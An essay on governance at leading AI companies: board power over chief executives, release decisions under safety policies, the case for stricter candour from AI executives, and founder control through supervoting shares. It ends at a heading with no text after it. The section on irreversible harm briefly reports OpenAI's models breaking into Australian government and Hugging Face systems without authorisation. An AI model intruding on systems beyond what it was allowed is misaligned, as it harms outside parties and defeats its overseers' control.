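# Whether AI companies need a different kind of chief executive, and how founder control shapes their governance

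## What does the head of an AI company decide, and who can overrule or remove them?

A handful of firms develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI). Like almost every large corporation, each has a chief executive, who runs it from day to day, and a board of directors, which appoints, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. These companies are unusual in how much harm they think their products could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a plan for models that could lead to "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers risks up to and including threats to human existence.

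If those warnings are even roughly right, the usual way of choosing and supervising a chief executive may not be good enough for these firms. Several of the people in charge are founders whom hardly anyone can remove. Judging whether that matters requires some knowledge of company law.

### Shareholders, directors and officers

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both incorporated in the US state of Delaware, like many large companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, shareholders elect the directors, and the board manages the business or directs the people who do. Most boards meet only a few times a year, so in practice they leave the company's officers, led by the chief executive, to run it. Shareholders cannot give the chief executive orders. If they want a new chief executive and the board disagrees, they have to replace the board.

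Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director at any time without giving a reason. If board members serve staggered terms, however, shareholders need cause unless the company's charter waives that rule. If the charter lets one class of shares elect certain directors, only the holders of that class can remove them without cause. A trust controls four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board through this kind of arrangement. Charters can also create supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares and can let a founder control board elections.

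A chief executive has much less legal protection against removal than a director. Officers serve on whatever terms the bylaws or the board set. Unless the charter or bylaws require more, a board can act by a majority vote of the directors present, as long as a majority of all directors attend. On a board of seven, three directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive at a meeting attended by four. A contract might require the company to pay severance, but it wouldn't prevent the dismissal.

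### One release, from advice to signature

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, the company's specialists write a Risk Report assessing what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and how well the safeguards work. Colleagues then look for flaws in it. The report and their criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any release that depends on it goes ahead.

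They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the directors, only afterwards. Anthropic requires approval of a report from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the dangers rival models already pose. The reports come out every three to six months, so the company will release some models between reports with only management's approval.

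The specialists in this process advise but cannot halt a model's training, release or operation. The Responsible Scaling Officer may have that power, since the officer's duties include approving releases. But the officer works in a company that the chief executive runs, and the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two.

Anthropic's board has enough general authority over the business to delay a release, withdraw a model or dismiss a chief executive who refuses to do either. The trust could replace directors who failed to act, but that would take longer. It is less clear whether the board expects to be consulted on such decisions. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit mandate in the company's prospectus for leaving them to the board.

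At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate also decides on the advice of a safety group, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, refers back to that rule. Stokel-Walker adds that a memorandum with California's attorney general lets a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent halt a release.

At both companies, a release normally goes ahead unless directors step in. Management would have to persuade a board whose approval was required, but directors who can only block a release have to notice the problem in time, find their own evidence and oppose the person they hired. Some releases also can't be undone. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), as Meta has done with some of its models, anyone can keep a copy.

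### Other decisions that set the job apart

AI companies have written their own thresholds for how much danger is acceptable, and they also revise them. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might release a model that posed "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Under the new policy, OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

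Anthropic moved in a similar direction. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not promise to do alone. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The directors are usually only informed about how the policy is applied.

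The allocation of computing power gets less attention than other decisions but may matter as much. The same chips can be used to study a model's dangers, train its successor or serve paying customers, and there are never enough of them. OpenAI makes its chief executive or a delegate responsible for resourcing its safety framework. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees whether the resources are sufficient. A chief executive could leave safety research short of computing power through many small allocations, none of which a director would think worth a vote.

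Boards commonly leave sales to management, and a military contract is legally a sale, even though its terms help determine what an army may do with a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's policy on catastrophic risk. A contract could pass that review and still raise serious objections about surveillance or targeting.

The chief executive also has to decide whether to slow down, alone or by agreement with competitors. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It has committed to delay in some circumstances, for instance if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In April, Anthropic (2026) also made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The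 argument about rivals is reasonable, but every company can make it, and a chief executive who refuses an agreement to slow down strengthens it for the others.

The harm from a mistake in any of these decisions could fall mostly on people who neither own the company nor deal with it, and company law offers them very little. Economists call this kind of harm an externality.

### What directors owe, and to whom

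Directors and officers have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for those they serve. In an ordinary Delaware company, they owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders. According to *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests first or to have the company break the law for profit. Care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what management gives them.

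Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, so long as most of them had no conflict of interest. The rule protects a board that holds back a lucrative model or approves a dangerous one after a proper briefing. It also covers hiring and firing executives, so a board has little to fear from the courts whether or not it restrains its chief executive.

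Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both public benefit corporations, a modified form of the ordinary for-profit company. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, so a board could put safety first nearly every time, or nearly never, and still claim to have balanced the three.

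Much then depends on who picks the directors. Both companies have given that power to a mission guardian, a body that can appoint directors to protect the company's purpose and doesn't have the usual investor's stake. Anthropic's guardian is the trust, and OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints and removes the commercial company's directors. The Foundation owns 26% of the business but, as a nonprofit, has no shareholders of its own to enrich.

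### Who can sue over a neglected purpose

The public cannot overrule or remove the head of an AI company, even if its stated purpose is to benefit humanity. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help, or to anyone else because of how the company's conduct affects them. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit with those people's interests and the public benefit, and only if they hold enough stock between them. In a private company they need 2% of the shares, which is $2 billion of stock if the company is worth $100 billion. In a listed company they need 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so a fairly small fund could now meet the threshold.

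The fund would still probably lose. The law treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance also doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith if the directors had no conflict of interest. Delaware companies may free their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty, so the fund would be paying lawyers to pursue a case that would win it no damages. If the case did force the company to be more cautious, the fund's own shares might fall.

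Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. The first ruling on the duties of its directors came in July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. In *Drakes Landing*, a private company had raised money from two existing investors on terms that could lift their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee that negotiated the deal. The court dismissed the claims, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to seek only the best price for shareholders. Because the plaintiffs complained about money, the case did not test what happens when directors neglect a public purpose. The law firm Weil describes the case law on these directors' duties as still scarce.

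Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that he knew of no way for the public to sue, and that the public benefit corporation form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". The legal scholar Michael Dorff has called benefit-corporation statutes "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, agrees and is more pessimistic, arguing that at best the statutes help companies that already want to behave responsibly. Joo writes mainly about statutes based on a model law rather than Delaware's own, but the argument seems right for Delaware as well. State attorneys general are another possible enforcer for OpenAI, because they supervise charities, including the OpenAI Foundation.

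### Power on paper and power in practice

The powers described so far are formal ones, granted by statutes, charters and bylaws. Practical power is the ability to use a formal right and get the intended result. OpenAI's board had the formal right to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and did so on 17 November 2023. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), nearly 670 of the company's roughly 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal.

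Staff have this kind of power because a board cannot make researchers stay. Investors have it because these companies keep needing money. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture investors in a typical start-up take board seats along with their shares, so their influence is also formal. OpenAI's directors did not answer to investors in 2023, but investor pressure still helped bring Altman back.

Suppliers can influence a company even if they have no vote. By 2024 Amazon and Google had invested about $6 billion in Anthropic, and Brian Israel, its general counsel, told TIME that neither held voting shares. But both also sell Anthropic the computing power it depends on, and no director could ignore a threat to withdraw it.

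Directors get most of their information from management, and this may be the hardest of these problems to fix by redrafting a charter. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. OpenAI says its leadership briefs the board's safety committee on evaluations of major new models. The board's stated complaint in 2023 was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and a board in that position can't be sure what else it has missed. Outsiders know even less. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

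A founder with a majority of the votes is safe from dismissal, but other people still have practical power over them. Staff can leave, investors can stop funding the company, and suppliers can stop selling it chips.

### Three questions that people run together

Complaints about the heads of AI companies tend to mix up who should hold the job, how much power it should carry, and who should check it, which are problems with different remedies. Someone who thinks a particular chief executive is dishonest wants a better person, and perhaps a test that would have kept this one out. Someone who thinks no individual should decide alone whether to release a dangerous model wants to take that decision away from the chief executive, even an admirable one. Someone who is content with both the chief executive and the job's powers might still want a board that sees the evidence early and can survive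 a confrontation.

Progress on one of these can leave the others unchanged. If Anthropic appointed a wiser chief executive, approving a release would still take the same two signatures. The chief executive would still influence how much computing power went to safety research and what the directors heard about the results, even if the board took over release decisions.

Choosing the right chief executive matters more when others have less power to check them. Adding overseers doesn't remove the need to judge character, because someone has to choose the overseers. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the selection of Anthropic's five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the company's founders helped choose the first trustees.

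## Do the stakes of AI justify a higher standard for the people in charge?

Every board expects its chief executive to be honest and competent, so a higher standard for the heads of AI companies has to mean something more. It could take three forms, and a reason for one isn't always a reason for the others. Directors might treat as misconduct things that other companies let pass, such as telling two colleagues different stories. They might act on weaker evidence, and dismiss someone they had good reason to doubt before anyone had proved a serious wrong. Or they might ask for more evidence before an appointment, and turn down candidates whose honesty was unknown.

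### Irreversible harm to people with no say

The basic argument is short:

1. A bad decision by the head of an AI company could cause enormous harm that nobody can undo.
2. Much of that harm would fall on people who did not choose the executive and cannot remove them.
3. Anyone with that sort of power over other people owes them more assurance beforehand than someone whose mistakes are small or easy to repair.
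4. So the heads of AI companies should meet a higher standard than other executives.

Most companies discover a bad chief executive through poor results. Sales fall, or a product injures someone, and the board looks for a replacement while the company compensates the people it hurt. This approach doesn't work if the first clear sign of bad judgment is a disaster, or if the damage is more than any company could pay for.

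A sceptic will dispute the first premise, since no AI system has yet caused harm on that scale. Executives at these companies are badly placed to make that objection. In *OpenAI #16*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a New Yorker article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which includes several of OpenAI's own warnings. Altman wrote in 2015 that a superhuman machine might wipe humanity out in pursuit of some unrelated goal. When OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to work on controlling such machines, its announcement raised the possibility of "human extinction".

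Other people can consistently believe that the danger is exaggerated. The argument is weaker for them, but it still applies because outsiders have already suffered smaller harms. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to the Australian government and to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither organization had any say in how OpenAI supervised its models.

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) makes the more radical complaint that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. If that is right, asking for better executives is not enough, because even an honest executive would be exposing people to a risk they never accepted. Better executives could still make harm less likely, which is worthwhile while no public body is deciding whether to allow deployment.

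### An executive's view of acceptable harm

In October 2026 an interviewer on a Politico podcast asked Altman how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he replied that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He said he would refuse a trade that guaranteed no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with AI. He made an exception for catastrophic risk, saying that the risks to accept are "bounded" ones "that we understand".

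Much of this is reasonable. Societies put up with road deaths because cars are useful, and a rule that prevented every misuse of AI would also prevent most uses of it. Altman also makes the serious point that severe restrictions would limit liberty by shutting most people out of the power and control that AI brings. And he was entitled to give his opinion. OpenAI had backed a Californian safety law that August and had even asked the state to extend it.

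But legislatures and regulators usually decide how much harm a society will tolerate from a useful product. Congress had passed no law on AI, so OpenAI was deciding this itself, and words like "bounded" leave its chief executive a lot of discretion. OpenAI had not authorised the break-ins that its models carried out that summer, which raises doubts about how well anyone there understood the risk beforehand.

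Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a regulator, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, that could require tests and audits and block or reverse a release. In November he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Five days later, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on such limits and have safeguards ready before each step up. That sounds more cautious than Altman's October remark, but it would still leave the companies to decide among themselves how much danger everyone else should live with.

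Someone who decides how much risk the public should bear is doing part of a public official's job. Democracies expect officials to give their reasons openly, declare their interests and step aside from decisions in which they have a stake. A chief executive could give reasons and declare interests, but couldn't step aside from every decision that affects the company's revenue. So Altman's remark is a better argument for being open about risk decisions, and for letting other people make some of them, than for requiring chief executives to be unusually virtuous.

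### Claims that outsiders cannot check

People outside an AI company can't examine an unreleased model, see the test results the company keeps private, or count the chips its safety researchers get. They have to rely on the honesty of whoever makes claims about these things. That honesty matters more than it would at a car company, because customers can test cars, like most products, and rivals can take them apart.

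In 2023 OpenAI promised its new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1% and 2%. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, called the effort "a pretty effective retention tool". He complained to the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, who by Farrow and Marantz's account told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

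OpenAI disputes that it kept its better hardware for work that made money. A member of its current alignment team, who posts under the name roon, says the team is one of the company's largest research programmes and among those with the most computing power. Both accounts could be true, since they describe different years. Outsiders can't verify either account now, and in 2023 they had little reason to doubt the promise.

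The law offers little help in holding AI executives to a higher standard. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that each company's board is in charge of its audits, and that no government body collects the results or can punish a breach. Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that no federal statute protects people at AI companies who disclose safety concerns. California does require these companies to publish a safety framework and to report any loss of control over a model.

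A good objection to the argument from secrecy is that if nobody can check on AI companies, the law should let somebody do so. A regulator that could run its own tests would do more for the public than a chief executive with a spotless record. The argument should therefore weaken as the law improves. I doubt that it would disappear, because inspectors rely on a company's own records and its staff's answers. An inspector who must treat every answer as a possible lie needs far more time and access than one who can trust most of them.

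### When small deceptions add up

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. Before the dismissal, he had gathered examples of what he saw as a pattern of deception. Farrow and Marantz found no single damning example, but an accumulation of incidents that people might dismiss individually. Sutskever concluded that such conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work).

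He seems to reason that directors and safety staff judge a model largely from what others in the company tell them, and that a slightly false report can tip a close decision. If the person in charge often distorts the truth a little, colleagues can't tell which reports to trust, and some will start distorting their own. On this reasoning, a company that has to decide whether a dangerous model is under control can tolerate far less of this than a furniture company can.

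Some of the alleged deceptions had nothing to do with safety. One was about who should appear on a live stream, and an executive who fudges that might still be scrupulous about an alarming test result. But directors can't wait to find out, because the lie that matters most may happen only once. They have to judge from smaller cases, though they can weigh those by subject. A misleading answer about safety requirements, which was also among the allegations, should count for much more than a muddle over a job offer.

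A board that acts on this kind of evidence will find it hard to explain its decision. Farrow told The Verge that after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's backers looked for the usual reasons for a sudden firing, such as embezzlement. He said the argument that small betrayals could add up to something serious in this industry "was largely lost". Altman attributes his behaviour to a wish to please people and avoid conflict. He accepts that it caused problems, especially earlier in his career, and says he has at least partly moved past it.

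### What OpenAI's founders asked for

OpenAI's founders worried from the start about who would control a successful AI project. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it might be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he suggested that five people, including himself and Musk, should govern the project, and that whoever ran the research team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". Both messages appear in the *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation drawn mostly from the later court case between the two men.

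In a message that November, Altman said he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted the researchers' employment contracts to mention the rule (OpenAI, 2024). The company's present framework no longer requires that consent.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders expected to need billions of dollars and were planning a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and initial control of the board. He thought the board might grow to sixteen people if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world", and that each member should understand the technology and have "strong & sensible morals".

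Sutskever and Brockman replied on 20 September 2017. They admitted that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world, because taking their own success seriously had felt hubristic. They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but they feared he would keep it when the time came. OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one, so they argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could do so himself.

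They offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves "easily firable". Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they hadn't been able to "fully trust" his judgments during the negotiation, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. He got the title anyway. Farrow and Marantz report that he privately agreed to resign if the other two both thought it necessary. All three men confirm the agreement, though Altman denies that it was a condition of his getting the job and Brockman calls it informal.

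OpenAI released the emails while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, and presumably chose them to embarrass him, but they are also awkward for its own leaders. In January 2018 Brockman listed "the moral high ground" as the organisation's biggest tool and wrote that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity", a duty Delaware law has never imposed on a company's directors.

These messages support a different argument for a higher standard. People who win money, staff and trust by promising to meet high standards give others a reason to hold them to that promise. OpenAI's early programmers took substantial pay cuts to work for what Altman told them would remain a nonprofit. Its leaders may have sincerely changed their minds, but the people who relied on the promise can still ask what happened to it. The argument is much weaker against Meta, which developed as an advertising business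 and never asked for that kind of trust.

Altman has wavered on whether AI executives should meet a higher standard. Farrow and Marantz asked him whether running an AI company came with "an elevated requirement of integrity". Until recently he had answered such questions with an unqualified yes, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes. This time he added that many businesses could have a "huge impact, good and bad, on society". He later told the reporters in another statement, "Yes, it demands a heightened level of integrity", and said he felt the weight of the responsibility every day.

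It would be unfair to hold him to an offhand remark that he then corrected. But many people would agree with it, and it contains a real argument.

### Other dangerous industries

Drug companies, banks and arms manufacturers can also do great harm to people who have no dealings with them. Most people don't think the head of a drug company needs to be unusually virtuous. If AI is similar, it would be consistent to hold its executives to the same standard.

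The comparison with drugs, banking and weapons is flawed because the public has other protection in those industries. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has judged the evidence, so patients depend much less on its chief executive's character. Some countries vet senior bankers. Governments buy most heavy weapons themselves and restrict where the rest can go. AI companies, by contrast, generally decide for themselves when a model is ready to release.

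So anyone who makes this argument should also want similarly strong outside controls on AI. Until those exist, the public is relying on AI executives in a way that it doesn't rely on the head of a drug company.

### Do ordinary standards already cover it?

Lying to the board about a safety matter would be grounds for dismissal at a shoe company. If ordinary standards already rule out serious dishonesty, AI companies need only apply them. Some people Farrow interviewed told him to forget the safety stakes, because the behaviour they described would be untenable for an executive at any major company. One OpenAI board member complained to him and Marantz about "a practical inability to govern the company".

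I find this objection the most persuasive, but boards often don't apply the ordinary standard. Farrow describes a founder culture in Silicon Valley that treats telling different groups conflicting things as an advantage, and investors can forgive a lot in a company that is growing fast. High stakes are a reason to stop forgiving that behavior. The difference between calling this a higher standard and calling it proper enforcement of the usual one is mostly a matter of wording.

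In practice, the disagreement is about evidence. An ordinary board will usually want one provable, serious incident before it removes a successful chief executive, whereas under Sutskever's argument it could act on many small ones. That makes wrongful dismissals more likely and rewards people who spread rumours. Farrow spent months investigating much graver allegations about Altman's private life, which competitors had been repeating, and found nothing to corroborate them. A board that acts on many small incidents has to make sure that each one happened.

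### Whether anyone can judge character

Musk's test of "strong & sensible morals" would be hard to apply. People disagree about what the phrase means, ambitious candidates know how to make a good impression, and someone who passes may change once in power. If character is that hard to predict, strict selection could mostly reward people who interview well.

OpenAI's history partly supports this. Its founders knew one another well and still misjudged one another. Sutskever doubted Altman in 2017, worked with him for six more years, voted to dismiss him, and then changed his mind within days. Some investors who helped bring Altman back told Farrow they had given him the benefit of the doubt. One now thinks Altman never faced enough of a reckoning to change.

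This is a strong objection to relying on a test before appointment, but a weaker one to standards of conduct in office. Directors can notice that a promised share of computing power never arrived, or that two officers received incompatible assurances, without having to theorize about anyone's character. They can also keep checking for as long as the person holds the job. Sutskever and Brockman seem to have recognized this in 2017, since they accepted that Musk might mean what he said about giving up control but objected to a structure that depended on his continuing to mean it.

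### Persuasion, speed and the next person in line

Someone at an AI company has to persuade investors to provide enormous sums, scarce researchers to join and suppliers to build for it years ahead, all at the same time. Altman told Farrow that his tendency to please people had caused problems but had also helped OpenAI grow so quickly, because it let him unite groups that wanted different things. A board that rejected every candidate with that ability might end up with an honest company that can't raise the money it needs.

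Persuading people doesn't require deceiving them, however. Some investors told Farrow that a gift for persuasion suits a founder better than the manager of a large company, because it causes discord. An executive can also use it on the people who are supposed to oversee them. One technology executive who had worked with Altman said that watching him win back his job was like watching an AGI "breaking out of the box".

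The argument for speed is that a careful company which falls behind loses its influence to a careless one. OpenAI's founders had something like this in mind when they set out to beat Google. But this argument can justify almost anything. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes executives who acknowledge that the technology could be catastrophic while they race to make it more powerful. Brockman's answer in 2018 was that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". A chief executive who can move fast is useful to the public only if they can also stop.

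Dismissing a flawed chief executive helps only if the successor is better, and the person dismissed can run a rival. Musk left OpenAI after losing the argument over control and later started xAI. Amodei left after falling out with Altman and co-founded Anthropic. Each departure added a competitor, though Amodei's supporters would say that Anthropic is a more careful one.

Directors should compare a chief executive with the likely successor, not an ideal one. But nearly everyone in this history has believed that somebody else would be worse. One reader of the *OpenAI email archives* comments that people like Musk and Altman tend to think they can do the most important thing much better than anyone else. If a board always accepted the argument that a successor would be worse, it could never dismiss anyone. It would also ignore how a dismissal affects other executives, who behave differently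 when they know the rule will be enforced.

### Do the researchers matter more?

A venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade argues, in Brookings' *Researchers United?*, that people who care about the future of AI should pay less attention to chief executives and more to the staff who build the models. Very few people can do this work. One technologist estimated that perhaps 100 people knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, although the number has grown since. They take years to train, and losing them could destroy a company, so they can make demands that other employees can't. They may also care more about the risks than their bosses do and be more willing to make sacrifices.

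There is some evidence for this. AI researchers have resisted military contracts and asked financial regulators to investigate their employer. Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI executives once discussed playing governments off against one another to raise money, and dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was never serious about it.

Staff don't always use their power for caution, though. In 2023 almost all of OpenAI's employees used it to bring back a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted. Many researchers also own shares, which gives them a reason to dislike a costly delay. The Brookings essay acknowledges other limits. Perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, management controls the budgets, and when people resign in protest others take their places, often with similar ideas. Leike had rare skills and led a team that the company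 had publicly promised to support, but by his colleagues' account he still couldn't get the team the chips.

The researchers' power may not last. Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was the ability to leave. They disagreed, saying that a company on track to AGI would be "much more important than any individual". If AI systems take over much of the research, human researchers will be easier to replace, and the people who control the systems will have less reason to listen to them. The choice of chief executive would then matter more, when the models are most dangerous.

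### Should safety depend on one person's judgment?

In May 2026 a federal jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue Altman over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in Fortune that the trial had focused on the wrong question. Musk and Altman had each presented himself as the person who would keep AI safe, and both had assumed that the future of AI depends on having "the right billionaire in the room". Gadinis thinks that good intentions are no substitute for a governance structure, and that AI safety shouldn't depend on one person having good judgment on a particular day.

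Gadinis wants companies to set safety policies through an open process that records expert advice, names the decision-makers and gives written reasons. Senior officers would be responsible for carrying out the policies, and accountable when a model crosses a capability threshold. The company would audit its own compliance and report to a board committee with enough independence and expertise to act on the results. Courts would then examine whether directors had followed a serious process, much as they do when a board sells a company. He calls this a "social business judgment standard".

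He is right about one version of the case for higher standards, in which a company finds an exceptionally good person and leaves that person with all the power. Even an honest and careful chief executive can be wrong, or tired, or too invested in a project to see its faults. Altman himself has worried publicly about a small group controlling AI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). Sutskever and Brockman made the same point in the founders' emails when they objected to a structure in which someone could become a dictator, whoever that turned out to be.

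But his argument works against higher personal standards only if a company has to choose between them and a better process, and it can have both. His own proposal would work badly without honest people. Experts can put their advice on record only if management shows them the relevant tests. A company that audits itself can mislead its auditors, and a board committee that depends on officers for information will learn only what they let it learn. Courts reviewing the paperwork afterwards would have trouble telling real deliberation from staged deliberation.

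Evidence about a person can also persuade people to want a better structure. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the AI critic Gary Marcus asks readers whether they would want Altman to decide alone to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Marcus wouldn't, and suggests outside review of Altman's decisions. It makes sense not to let any other chief executive decide that alone either. Outside review would still work better with a chief executive who answers the reviewers' questions truthfully.

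Gadinis therefore shows that high personal standards are not enough, but not how high they should be. I think the arguments justify a stricter standard of candour, especially towards the board and anyone else who must judge whether a model is safe. Directors can at least partly observe candour, and it makes every other check work better. The case for requiring unusual wisdom or goodness is much weaker, because nobody knows how to test for either, and a company that believed its chief executive had them might see less need for checks.

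## How do founders keep control of AI companies, and which of them have it?

A stricter standard for chief executives does little good if nobody can enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX each control most of their company's votes, so in practice nobody can remove them without their consent. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the two founders together hold a majority of the votes, but neither is chief executive. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei run OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither can choose most of his company's directors.

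### Ten votes a share

Founders usually own less of their company every year, because they sell shares to raise money and give more to staff. If every share had one vote, most founders would lose control long before the company was large. Supervoting shares carry more than one vote each, so founders who hold them can keep control as their ownership shrinks.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 13 shares with ten votes each, and everybody else owns the other 87, with one vote each. The founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60%, which is enough to win every ordinary shareholder vote, including the election of directors.

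More generally, if a founder owns a fraction s of the shares, and those shares carry k votes each while everyone else's carry one, the founder has ks / (ks + 1 − s) of the votes. That is more than half whenever s is greater than 1/(k + 1). At ten votes a share, the founder needs just over one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%. So the company in the example could issue another 42 ordinary shares to other people, and the founder would still have 130 votes to their 129.

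Meta is very close to the example. According to its *Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg controlled about 342 million of Meta's 2.54 billion shares in April 2026. Those shares were 13.5% of the total and gave him 60.8% of the votes.

Alphabet also has a class of shares with no votes, which it uses to pay its staff. These made up 45% of its shares in April 2026, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Each new one reduces the founders' portion of the profits but not their voting power. Anthropic's seven founders have a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, however many other shares the company issues, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Arrangements like these are common in the industry, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went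 public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

### When the extra votes end

A sunset clause ends the extra votes after a set time or event. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, asked Musk and SpaceX's board for one in a letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). The council wants extra votes to end within seven years of a company's listing unless each class of shareholders votes to keep them. SpaceX went ahead without a time limit. Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet have also asked for a seven-year phase-out, and both boards opposed it.

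Google listed in 2004 and Meta, then called Facebook, in 2012. If a clause had ended the founders' extra votes seven years after listing, Google's founders would have lost theirs in 2011 and Zuckerberg his in 2019. Zuckerberg would still have about twice as many shares as BlackRock, the largest outside holder that Meta lists, but he would need other shareholders' support to win a vote.

A seven-year clause may be too long for an AI company. It would have left Musk in control of SpaceX until 2033, and if AI advances as fast as he and his rivals predict, many of the most important decisions about the technology will come before then.

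A clause tied to an event, such as the founder's retirement, could take effect earlier. SpaceX's supervoting shares become ordinary shares when their owner sells them. But they keep their extra votes if they pass to family members or certain trusts, so Musk's heirs could inherit control of the company. When other holders sell their supervoting shares, Musk holds a larger proportion of those that remain.

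### A choice of state law

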